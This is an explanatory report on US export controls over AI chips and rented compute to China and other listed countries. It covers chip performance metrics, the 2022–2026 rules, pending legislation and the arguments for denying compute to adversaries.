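# Should AI chips and computing power be supplied to strategic adversaries?

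## What is supplied, who controls it and who counts as an adversary

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on which foreign buyers may have the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022, and two administrations have since tightened, loosened and rewritten them. A company can get processing power, called compute, by buying chips, renting time on chips in someone else's data centre, or designing chips and paying a factory to make them. American officials have at various times tried to limit each route.

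Supporters of the controls argue that compute is the one ingredient of advanced AI that the United States and its allies can keep from a rival. Some critics expect the controls to lose American companies a large market and speed up China's own chip industry. Others would allow limited sales, and still others fear that denying China compute will make a war or an unsafe race more likely.

### What training and running a model consume

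An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. To train one, a developer feeds it text or other data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Running the finished model for a user is called inference. Both training and inference consist almost entirely of multiplying large grids of numbers. This is why graphics processors (GPUs), which do many small calculations at once, suit AI better than ordinary processors do, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

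The cost of a training run follows from simple arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

Cost = total operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H800, a chip made for the Chinese market under earlier US rules, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second. If a developer achieves a quarter of that peak and pays $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Ten thousand chips would finish it in about 47 days.

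The final training run is only the last step in developing a model. Developers spend far more on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models they never release. Denain and Wu put the final runs at 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, they put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. A firm behind the frontier should in theory need fewer experiments, since it can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is only 2.7 points above OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

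Inference needs more compute as the number of users grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) traces OpenAI's capacity from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. A chip shortage therefore forces a country to choose between training better models, running more experiments and serving more people, rather than simply preventing it from training a model.

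### Why chips and not ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the standard case for treating compute as a point of control. Large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in big buildings that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them, and officials can count them and measure their speed. A handful of firms dominate several steps in making them, so a government has to act in only a few places.

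The other ingredients have none of these properties. Ideas spread through published papers and engineers who change jobs, anyone can copy data at almost no cost, and a trained model is a file that crosses borders easily. In 2024, for example, the Chinese company Alibaba released more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family with open weights (the numbers that make up a model, free to download). *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that American and Chinese researchers used Chinese open models at broadly similar rates.

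The contrast is strongest when chips leave the factory and weaker after they are sold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on the ability to check who uses a chip after its sale, but don't provide that ability. Chips are supposed to be easy to count, yet estimates of how many smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 differ more than fivefold. The industry may also become less concentrated. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours using compute to govern AI, concedes that countries could eventually build their own chip production, which would remove the opportunity to do so.

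### The supply chain, step by step

American companies dominate chip design, and Nvidia leads by a wide margin. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that its American competitors AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap, but that there has been no major shift in the market.

No single country controls the supply of all the machines needed to turn a chip design into silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese and American firms supply much of the other equipment, which deposits, etches, coats and inspects the layers of a chip.

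Taiwan dominates fabrication, the making of the processors. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, produces Nvidia's leading chips, and Samsung of South Korea is the next most important allied manufacturer. South Korea dominates high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, followed by the American firm Micron. Memory is a bottleneck because a fast processor idles if its data arrive slowly, and processor speed has grown faster than memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the speed of Nvidia's best chips at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubles about every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth take more than three years to double.

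Taiwanese contract manufacturers assemble most AI servers, often for American brands. The United States hosts the most AI data-centre capacity, and American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle dominate the last step, renting that capacity out over a network. Much of it is available to users other than the best-known AI laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied American developers together probably used less than half.

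The US government can control Nvidia's chip designs and American cloud services on its own. For chipmaking machines, fabrication and memory, it needs the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate, or it must claim legal authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology, which it also does.

### Five ways to supply an adversary, and how far each can be undone

Selling finished chips is the simplest form of supply and one of the hardest to reverse. A government can stop future shipments, but chips already delivered keep working for years under the buyer's control. They lose value as newer chips improve. If chip speed keeps doubling every 1.4 years, the best new chip after four years will be about seven times as fast as the one sold. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working without a renewed licence, which would let the seller cut off their use after delivery.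 According to Ansari, such mechanisms still lack working prototypes, and one estimate is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely.

Chipmaking equipment gives a buyer a more lasting capability than finished chips do. Feith (2026), a Hudson Institute fellow who favours strict controls, testified to the US Senate in *AI and the American Dream* that finished chips give China compute now, while the machines let it make advanced chips later. A factory built with foreign machines can keep making processors long after the seller decides to stop selling, and its engineers learn by using them. The seller keeps some leverage because the machines need spare parts and servicing, but that leverage shrinks as the buyer learns to manage without them.

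Renting is the easiest form of supply to stop. The customer uses chips in a data centre that someone else owns, which officials call remote access. If the owner cuts the connection, the customer loses the compute but keeps any models it has already trained. A rule that the US government issued in November 2026 requires data centres that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies to obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can also need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The US could not enforce a similar order on chips that had been sold and shipped to China. Even with rented chips, stopping access depends on the owner complying,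 and many owners are not American.

Building data centres in third countries falls between a sale and a rental. An American operator that owns the building can turn a customer away, but if a local company owns it, the US government has to rely on the terms of the original export and the threat of withholding the next generation of chips, and a host government that fell out with the United States could seize the hardware.

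The last form is access to trained models, and the developer's control depends on how it provides that access. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can close a customer's account, but it cannot recover what the customer has learned. A determined customer can learn a lot by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges in this way. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The US also has fewer rules for models than for chips. The November rule abolished the export classification for model weights, which was part of an earlier scheme that officials had declined to enforce. But it requires a licence when a data centre rents out covered compute to train or supply models for restricted customers, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License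 Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

### Who counts as a strategic adversary

US chip rules do not use the phrase "strategic adversary" but apply to a list of countries called Country Group D:5, plus Macau. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, defines the group in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* as the countries under a US arms embargo and defers to the State Department wherever the two agencies' lists differ. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) counts 22 countries within the reach of the new rule. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic, which nobody regards as competitors in AI. Membership also changes with diplomacy. The White House lifted its arms embargo on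 Cambodia in October 2025, and BIS (2026) took the country off the list the following February.

The chip rules assign nationality to companies as well as places. A data centre in Malaysia counts as Chinese if the company that owns it, or that company's ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China.

Two other official lists come closer to the ordinary meaning of "adversary", though neither determines who may buy chips. The eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries* contains the Commerce Department's list, which is based on a finding of long-term or serious conduct against US national security. It covers China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro, and it applies only to rules on foreign technology in American networks. The eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern* contains the Attorney General's list for transfers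 of sensitive personal data, which is nearly identical but has Venezuela in place of Maduro.

The word "adversary" matters more in argument than in law. Feith speaks of hostile powers and says the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. Jin and colleagues call China the "principal competitor" of the United States in AI. Someone who thinks of a country as a competitor can accept a trade that makes both sides richer, but someone who thinks of it as an adversary will first ask what its army gains. The choice of word already reflects much of the disagreement over chips, which no official list of adversaries can settle.

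Nearly all of the debate concerns China because it is the only listed state that could use very large numbers of AI chips for frontier AI. Feith grants that China has strong engineers, abundant electricity, capable AI companies and a government willing to spend. It also publishes more AI research than any other country. Russia, Iran and North Korea matter for military uses on a smaller scale and as possible destinations for smuggled goods.

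### Who has a stake

The US government does not have a single position. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an odd way for an agency to describe its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split between agencies, and notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. Members of Congress have their own interest in taking back some control over the decision. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills Feith endorsed in June 2026, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive chip licences.

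Nvidia and AMD want to sell. Nvidia has large sums at stake. A licence requirement on the H20, a chip it had designed for China, led to a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and longtime chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company for now, but Nvidia's commercial interest in selling does not depend on who runs the company.

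The AI laboratories also have interests, which readers overlook more often. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it, so while chips are scarce, each chip sold to China is unavailable to them or the companies they rent from. Chinese developers also give away models that compete with theirs. When Anthropic argues for strict controls, as it has for years, it is asking the government to hold back companies that compete with it. These interests don't make Anthropic's case for controls or Nvidia's case for selling wrong, but both deserve the same skepticism.

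Chinese AI companies mostly want the best chips they can get, and executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have spoken publicly of shortages. Huawei, which sells its own Ascend chips, gains when Nvidia is absent from the Chinese market. Beijing has to weigh these competing interests, and its five-year plans make technological self-reliance a national priority. The Trump administration cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale to China in December 2025, but Feith says none had arrived by April 2026, and he suspects Chinese reluctance is as much the reason as American licensing. He suggests that some officials in Beijing may want to force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for something better. Beijing also bargains over American restrictions. When Washington tried in 2025 to extend its blacklist automatically to companies majority-owned by listed firms, China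 threatened retaliation and the administration shelved the rule.

Chinese tenants bring revenue to the countries that host data centres, and they come for American chips. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have the most immediate stake, because since November 2026 exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to any of them, except to qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent.

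## How US export rules decide who may buy AI chips

An American company that wants to sell an AI chip to a Chinese customer first has to work out whether the chip is powerful enough to need an export licence. If it is, the company's chances depend on which standard officials apply. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will refuse unless the applicant can show a strong reason for an exception. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale on its merits and may still refuse.

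The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change the standard quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, exempts it from the usual duty to give advance notice and invite comments. BIS noted this exemption in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that made sales of Nvidia's H200 possible.

### From the first controls to the H200

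On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them and computers that contain them, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The controls covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the data links on its best processors and selling the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800.

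The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the test of data links and judged chips by their speed, or by their speed relative to their size, which brought both of Nvidia's China models under the controls. It also extended the controls to chips bound for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. BIS described the rules as limiting China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower chip, to comply with the new limits.

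In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, which halted sales. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips it licensed. On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the government received 25%. The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 by the official measure. BIS turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026.

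On 19 November 2026, BIS restricted chip rentals. Within a year, the government had made it easier to sell chips to companies inside China and harder to rent chips to the same companies elsewhere.

### How officials measure a chip

The rules rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula counts this as two operations, so it doubles the multiply-accumulate rate. Chipmakers already count both when they advertise speed, so one can simply multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

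The formula includes bit length because a chip that works with shorter numbers can process more of them. The H200 is about twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, so its TPP is the same at both lengths, and Nvidia could not lower it by choosing which speed to quote. The calculation uses "dense" speeds, which assume the chip does every multiplication. Makers often advertise a figure twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip half of them.

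The January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the rate at which memory feeds the processor) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These are the makers' figures for four chips, with the TPP that follows from them:

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Under both January 2026 limits? |
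|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.44 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

A second National Law Review article (2026), on the November rule, gives the same TPP figures as the first for the H200, MI325X and B200. The MI325X is only 81 points under the TPP limit, and BIS names it in the rule as an example of a qualifying chip, so BIS probably set the limit to fit it. The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits.

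TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which is an important weakness because a chip generating text often spends more time waiting for its memory than calculating. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth, so it is considerably better at inference than its TPP suggests.

### What an exporter must show to sell an H200

A chip must fall under the two limits and also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. That prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip to fall just below the limits, as it did with the H800 and H20.

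The exporter must then certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, including new ones, or take factory capacity away from equally advanced or better chips for American users. It must also report how many units it has shipped for use in the United States. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to American customers for domestic use. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American users, for example, it could send at most 300,000 to China and Macau combined. Because the cap applies to each product separately, it allows large exports of a chip that sold well in America but would allow almost none of a chip made only for China, as the H20 was.

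A laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves. The lab must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It checks that the chips perform as the licence application describes, but it may test only a sample that it chooses from each batch.

The last group of conditions concerns the buyer. The exporter must certify that the sale does not break the existing bans on military users and uses. The buyer must screen its own customers, describe its physical security and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips over a network. The application must also list any remote users with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Macau or Venezuela. Much of this relies on information from the buyer.

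An exporter that meets every condition qualifies only for a case-by-case review. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

The rule eases sales only to users in China and Macau, and only for chips shipped from the United States. Sales to Russia or Iran still face a presumption of denial, and so do sales to a Chinese company's data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. An application to sell H200s to a Chinese company could therefore be reviewed more favourably if the chips were going to Shanghai than if they were going to Kuala Lumpur, where foreign officials might find it easier to inspect them.

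### The 25% tariff

The government collects its 25% as an import tariff, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS from charging for a licence application. Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026 on a narrow class of AI chips that includes the H200. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which permits tariffs on national-security grounds.

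The January rule allows case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, and the testing must happen there too. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring chips for China into the United States, where they incur the tariff, and then export them. Without the rule's conditions, it would not need to do this. The tariff on a chip valued at $30,000 would be $7,500. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt. The tariff makes approved chips more expensive but does not control who uses them afterwards.

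### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. According to the second National Law Review article, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), targets this business. It refers to "super intelligence" chips because a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official documents. The rule is already in force, but BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

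The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the site gives restricted customers more than a set amount of compute. A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is restricted. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers an intermediary from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

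The limit is 12 million TPP, summed over all the chips that restricted customers can access. It applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which share work over a network as a single pool. Suppose an operator rents 500 H200s to Chinese companies at each of two sites. Each site is under the limit on its own, at about 7.9 million TPP, but if the operator runs the two as one system, they count together and the total of about 15.8 million is over it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping compute for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

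News reports have translated this limit into very different numbers of chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate of about 750, while another account put it at about 330. Both are right, but they assume different chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333 B200s

The estimate of 750 chips also applies to the older H100, which has the same TPP as the H200. The same limit allows only about 222 of Nvidia's newer B300s. As chips get faster, a fixed TPP limit allows fewer of them but the same total compute.

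That total is small by the standards of frontier AI. The training run of 10^25 operations in the earlier example took ten thousand chips about 47 days. With 757 H200s at the same efficiency, it would take about 20 months. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced, would have let a customer obtain more than twice as much compute each year without a licence.

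An exporter cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely. The exporter must therefore collect evidence of how the data centre screens its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide that evidence, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

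A data centre must get a licence when the use of its installed chips changes, even if it had no part in the original export. American operators abroad are not exempt. According to the National Law Review article, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have never been exported. On that reading, the rule would not stop a Chinese company that could no longer rent chips in Johor from renting them in Virginia.

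Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, ending on 17 February 2027. Those without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale note that BIS has not said which existing prohibition such a licence would lift, or defined the "significant" compute that triggers the deadline, although "significant" seems to mean above the 12,000,000 limit. Applications get case-by-case review, so a licence is possible.

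The rule has one large exclusion, for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that a user sees next. BIS considers them less of a security threat. To qualify, the compute must serve only systems that rank, filter or suggest content, and the exporter must file a report. A Chinese video company could therefore use the exclusion to rent thousands of chips to choose clips for its users, but not to generate the clips.

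The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies however the chips will be used, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will reach prohibited buyers. Suppliers to the exempt American companies and their subsidiaries must report each month. These reports must name every party to the transaction and its ultimate parent, and give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination, according to the National Law Review (2026) summary of the rule. Officials reviewing other applications will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS.

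The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to have a foreign factory make an AI chip it has designed. The factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, and BIS has removed two ways of showing this for designers from restricted countries and from the five countries above. The change also affects some US partners. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli chip designers will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

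### Whether BIS has authority over a service

Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border or change hands. A customer who rents compute receives neither a chip nor a copy of its design, which is why BIS earlier advised that computing services fell outside its rules.

In the November rule, BIS tries to keep its controls tied to the chip. Its regulations already cover a "transfer" of a controlled item within a foreign country, and BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer. On this view, a data centre that begins to serve a Chinese company has put a controlled American chip to a new use and needs permission, just as it would if it sold the chip.

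WilmerHale doubts that the statute authorises the rule, since the rule appears to regulate a service, often one that a foreign company provides. It notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over cloud access. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. Having supported the bill, BIS will have some difficulty arguing that it already had this power. Its legal case is weakest where a foreign operator changes customers long after the chips arrived. The case is stronger when BIS refuses to license a new shipment because of what the data centre will do with the chips, since that is an ordinary export control.

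The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. BIS now maintains that this always included chips in a data centre where such a company used more than half of the total compute, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The test has no minimum size, so a Chinese company that rented 60 of the 100 chips at a small site would be over the 50% line despite being far below the new 12,000,000 limit. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and the second National Law Review article ridicules the idea that companies had this rule for years without seeing it. Companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud services have a reasonable complaint.

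Even if BIS lost in court on rented compute, it could still withhold the next generation of chips from data centres that ignored it.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defence bill

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from BIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). In June the act's sponsor, the Florida Republican Brian Mast, proposed adding a detailed version to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Mast, 2026).

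Mast's text divides AI chips into two classes. "Covered" chips include those with either a TPP of at least 4,800 or memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. The H20 is covered because of its memory bandwidth, despite its low TPP. At least 30 days before approving a licence for a covered chip, BIS would have to send Congress the application and certify, among other things, that the buyer does not support the Chinese military. Congress could then block the sale with a joint resolution. But the president could veto the resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him, so the review would mainly give opponents of a sale time and information.

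"Restricted" chips would face an outright ban. They include chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as the B200, and slower chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that first went on sale after 1 January 2026. The H200 and MI325X would remain covered rather than restricted, but Nvidia could not release a new chip of similar speed for China.

The June text would also immediately cancel existing licences for covered chips, including the H200, and require BIS to reject new applications until 14 days after the government gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It sets no deadline for that strategy, so the halt could last as long as officials took to write it.

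Some accounts say the Blackwell ban lasts 18 months, others say two years, and others call it permanent. Mast's text has no end date, which supports "permanent". But it would allow BIS to change the technical limits, under strict conditions, from 24 months after the strategy reached Congress, so the ban could become narrower after about two years. The 18-month figure comes from a later stage of the negotiations, when Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 on a ban of "at least 18 months" on Blackwell-class chips. Negotiators had not yet released the final text. Until they do, her figure, which is a minimum, is the best guide.

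*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. According to Kasanmascheff, the House version had no comparable chip ban, and on 23 November the ban was only a proposed Senate amendment. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the ban on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Eastland's sources told her that the package would also contain the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips after export, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment.

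A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had defeated a milder measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. Nvidia's position in Congress has since weakened. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) links the new push to the scandal over Jensen Huang's affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. US officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned. Senators questioned him about the company's compliance on the day that Scott gave his consent.

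As of 4 December, both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law. Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China. Conflict over the H200 is more likely, because he chose to allow its sale to China and the June version of the bill would suspend those sales. The immediate commercial loss might be small, though, since Nvidia had already announced it was no longer selling the H200 there.

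## The case for denying compute to adversaries

Supporters of the chip bills before Congress mostly make the same argument, though they hope for different things from it. In their terms it runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI gives a state military and economic power.
2. Compute limits how much advanced AI a state can build and run.
3. China has much less compute than it wants.
4. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips and of the machines that make them.
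5. So selling chips to China gives up an advantage that the United States cannot get back.

Feith told the Senate that AI lets states direct force at individuals. His examples are Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of the 2025 war, and the control a police state gains over people through their biometric scans, location data and medical records. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) adds that dictators have always needed many people to carry out repression and that AI may remove that need. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that even parity in AI would favour China, which could steer more talent and money into military uses. Feith does not say how much compute the Israeli strikes took, and precise targeting falls far short of proving that the largest models will decide wars.

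*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) reports that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Clever methods can stretch a small stock of chips, but Anthropic replies that developers need chips to run the experiments that produce those methods. McGuire thinks the American lead rests only on compute, because China matches or beats the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Anthropic says American companies also have far more capital. If Anthropic is right, allowing sales would harm the American lead less than McGuire fears, since Chinese companies would struggle to pay for enough chips to catch up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable" factor, which is a more modest claim than McGuire's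 and easier to defend.

The estimates all show a large chip shortage in China, but fewer of them are independent than it seems. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. McGuire assumed that China would produce far more, two million chips, and still put its computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's. Anthropic's figures match McGuire's, and Feith also uses McGuire's forecast that Nvidia's best chip will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's output at less than 1% of its American competitors'.

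Huawei's AI chip shipments are growing quickly from a very low base. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former Republican congressman who opposes the bills, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and treats this as a sign that the controls are failing. Doubling the half-year figure gives about 1.1 million for the year, close to McGuire's middle forecast of one million, which he put at under 3% of Nvidia's computing power.

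Two arguments support the claim that the advantage cannot be recovered. First, buyers keep the chips already delivered. Second, Amodei expects AI systems to help build better AI systems, which might make a temporary lead last. He calls this a possibility, and Feith and McGuire don't need it to make their case.

### Relative gains

Economists usually count a trade as good if both sides gain. Realist scholars of international politics also ask who gains more, since one state may later use its gains against the other. They call this a concern with relative gains.

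Arithmetic shows why the concern is so strong with chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that under tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, or 11 units to 1. If Nvidia made one extra unit and sold it to China, both countries might be better off, but the American lead would fall from 11 times to 5.5. If Nvidia took the unit from American customers instead, the lead would fall to 5. Most of that drop comes from doubling China's small stock, and very little comes from reducing the American supply.

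*Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade* (Gowa 1989) centres its theory on the link between trade and military power. Trade lets a country get the same goods with less labour and capital, and its government can use what is freed up for its armed forces. For example, a country that needs ten million farm workers to feed itself might import the same food by employing eight million people in export industries, leaving two million who can make artillery shells. Gowa calls such effects security externalities. They benefit a country when its trading partner is an ally and harm it when the partner is an adversary, but the companies doing the trading have no reason to take them into account.

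She concluded that free trade among allies does better in a world of two blocs than in one of several powers, partly because allies in a two-bloc world cannot easily threaten to leave. Amodei's June 2026 proposal looks much like her two-bloc world. According to The Decoder's summary, he wants a coalition of democracies that shares supply chains and denies adversaries access to them.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long 2003) notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether military alliances increase trade. *Arming in the Global Economy* (2019) presents a model in which trade between two adversaries reduces each one's incentive to arm, for any given level of arming by the other, because arming changes the prices at which they trade. In the model, total arming falls, although one adversary may arm more if their resources differ enough.

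On its own, Gowa's point would also count against selling China soybeans. Advocates of denial can single out chips because a chip can do military work itself, as well as saving labour elsewhere. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* models such dual-use goods, which include drones as well as semiconductors. It estimates from observed policy choices that the value placed on winning a conflict is 2.5 times annual US output, or about $75 trillion. Nvidia's recent sales of less advanced chips to China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, come to nearly $10 billion a year. If the $75 trillion is the difference in value between certain defeat and certain victory, a fall of little more than 0.01 percentage points in the chance of winning would outweigh a year of those sales.

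This calculation explains why people who expect a conflict consider the lost sales trivial. But it is also weak, because nobody can measure a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point, and the same reasoning could justify banning almost any export.

### What the controls are for

The holders of this argument have at least four purposes, and each leads to a different policy.

McGuire wants to make the American lead in AI as large as possible. Smith and Burack (2025), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, want to "protect and prolong" that lead during a critical period. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. This goal depends on the gap between the two countries' total compute, so it makes little difference whether a chip goes to a bank or an army, or whether the customer buys or rents it. Small leaks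 are tolerable, and Amodei doubts that officials ever meant the controls to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. A rule with this purpose would limit China's total compute from every source and could in principle allow some sales. McGuire therefore warns about the volume of H200 sales. Three million in a year would be only 9% of Nvidia's output, but more compute than he expects China to produce in any year before 2028.

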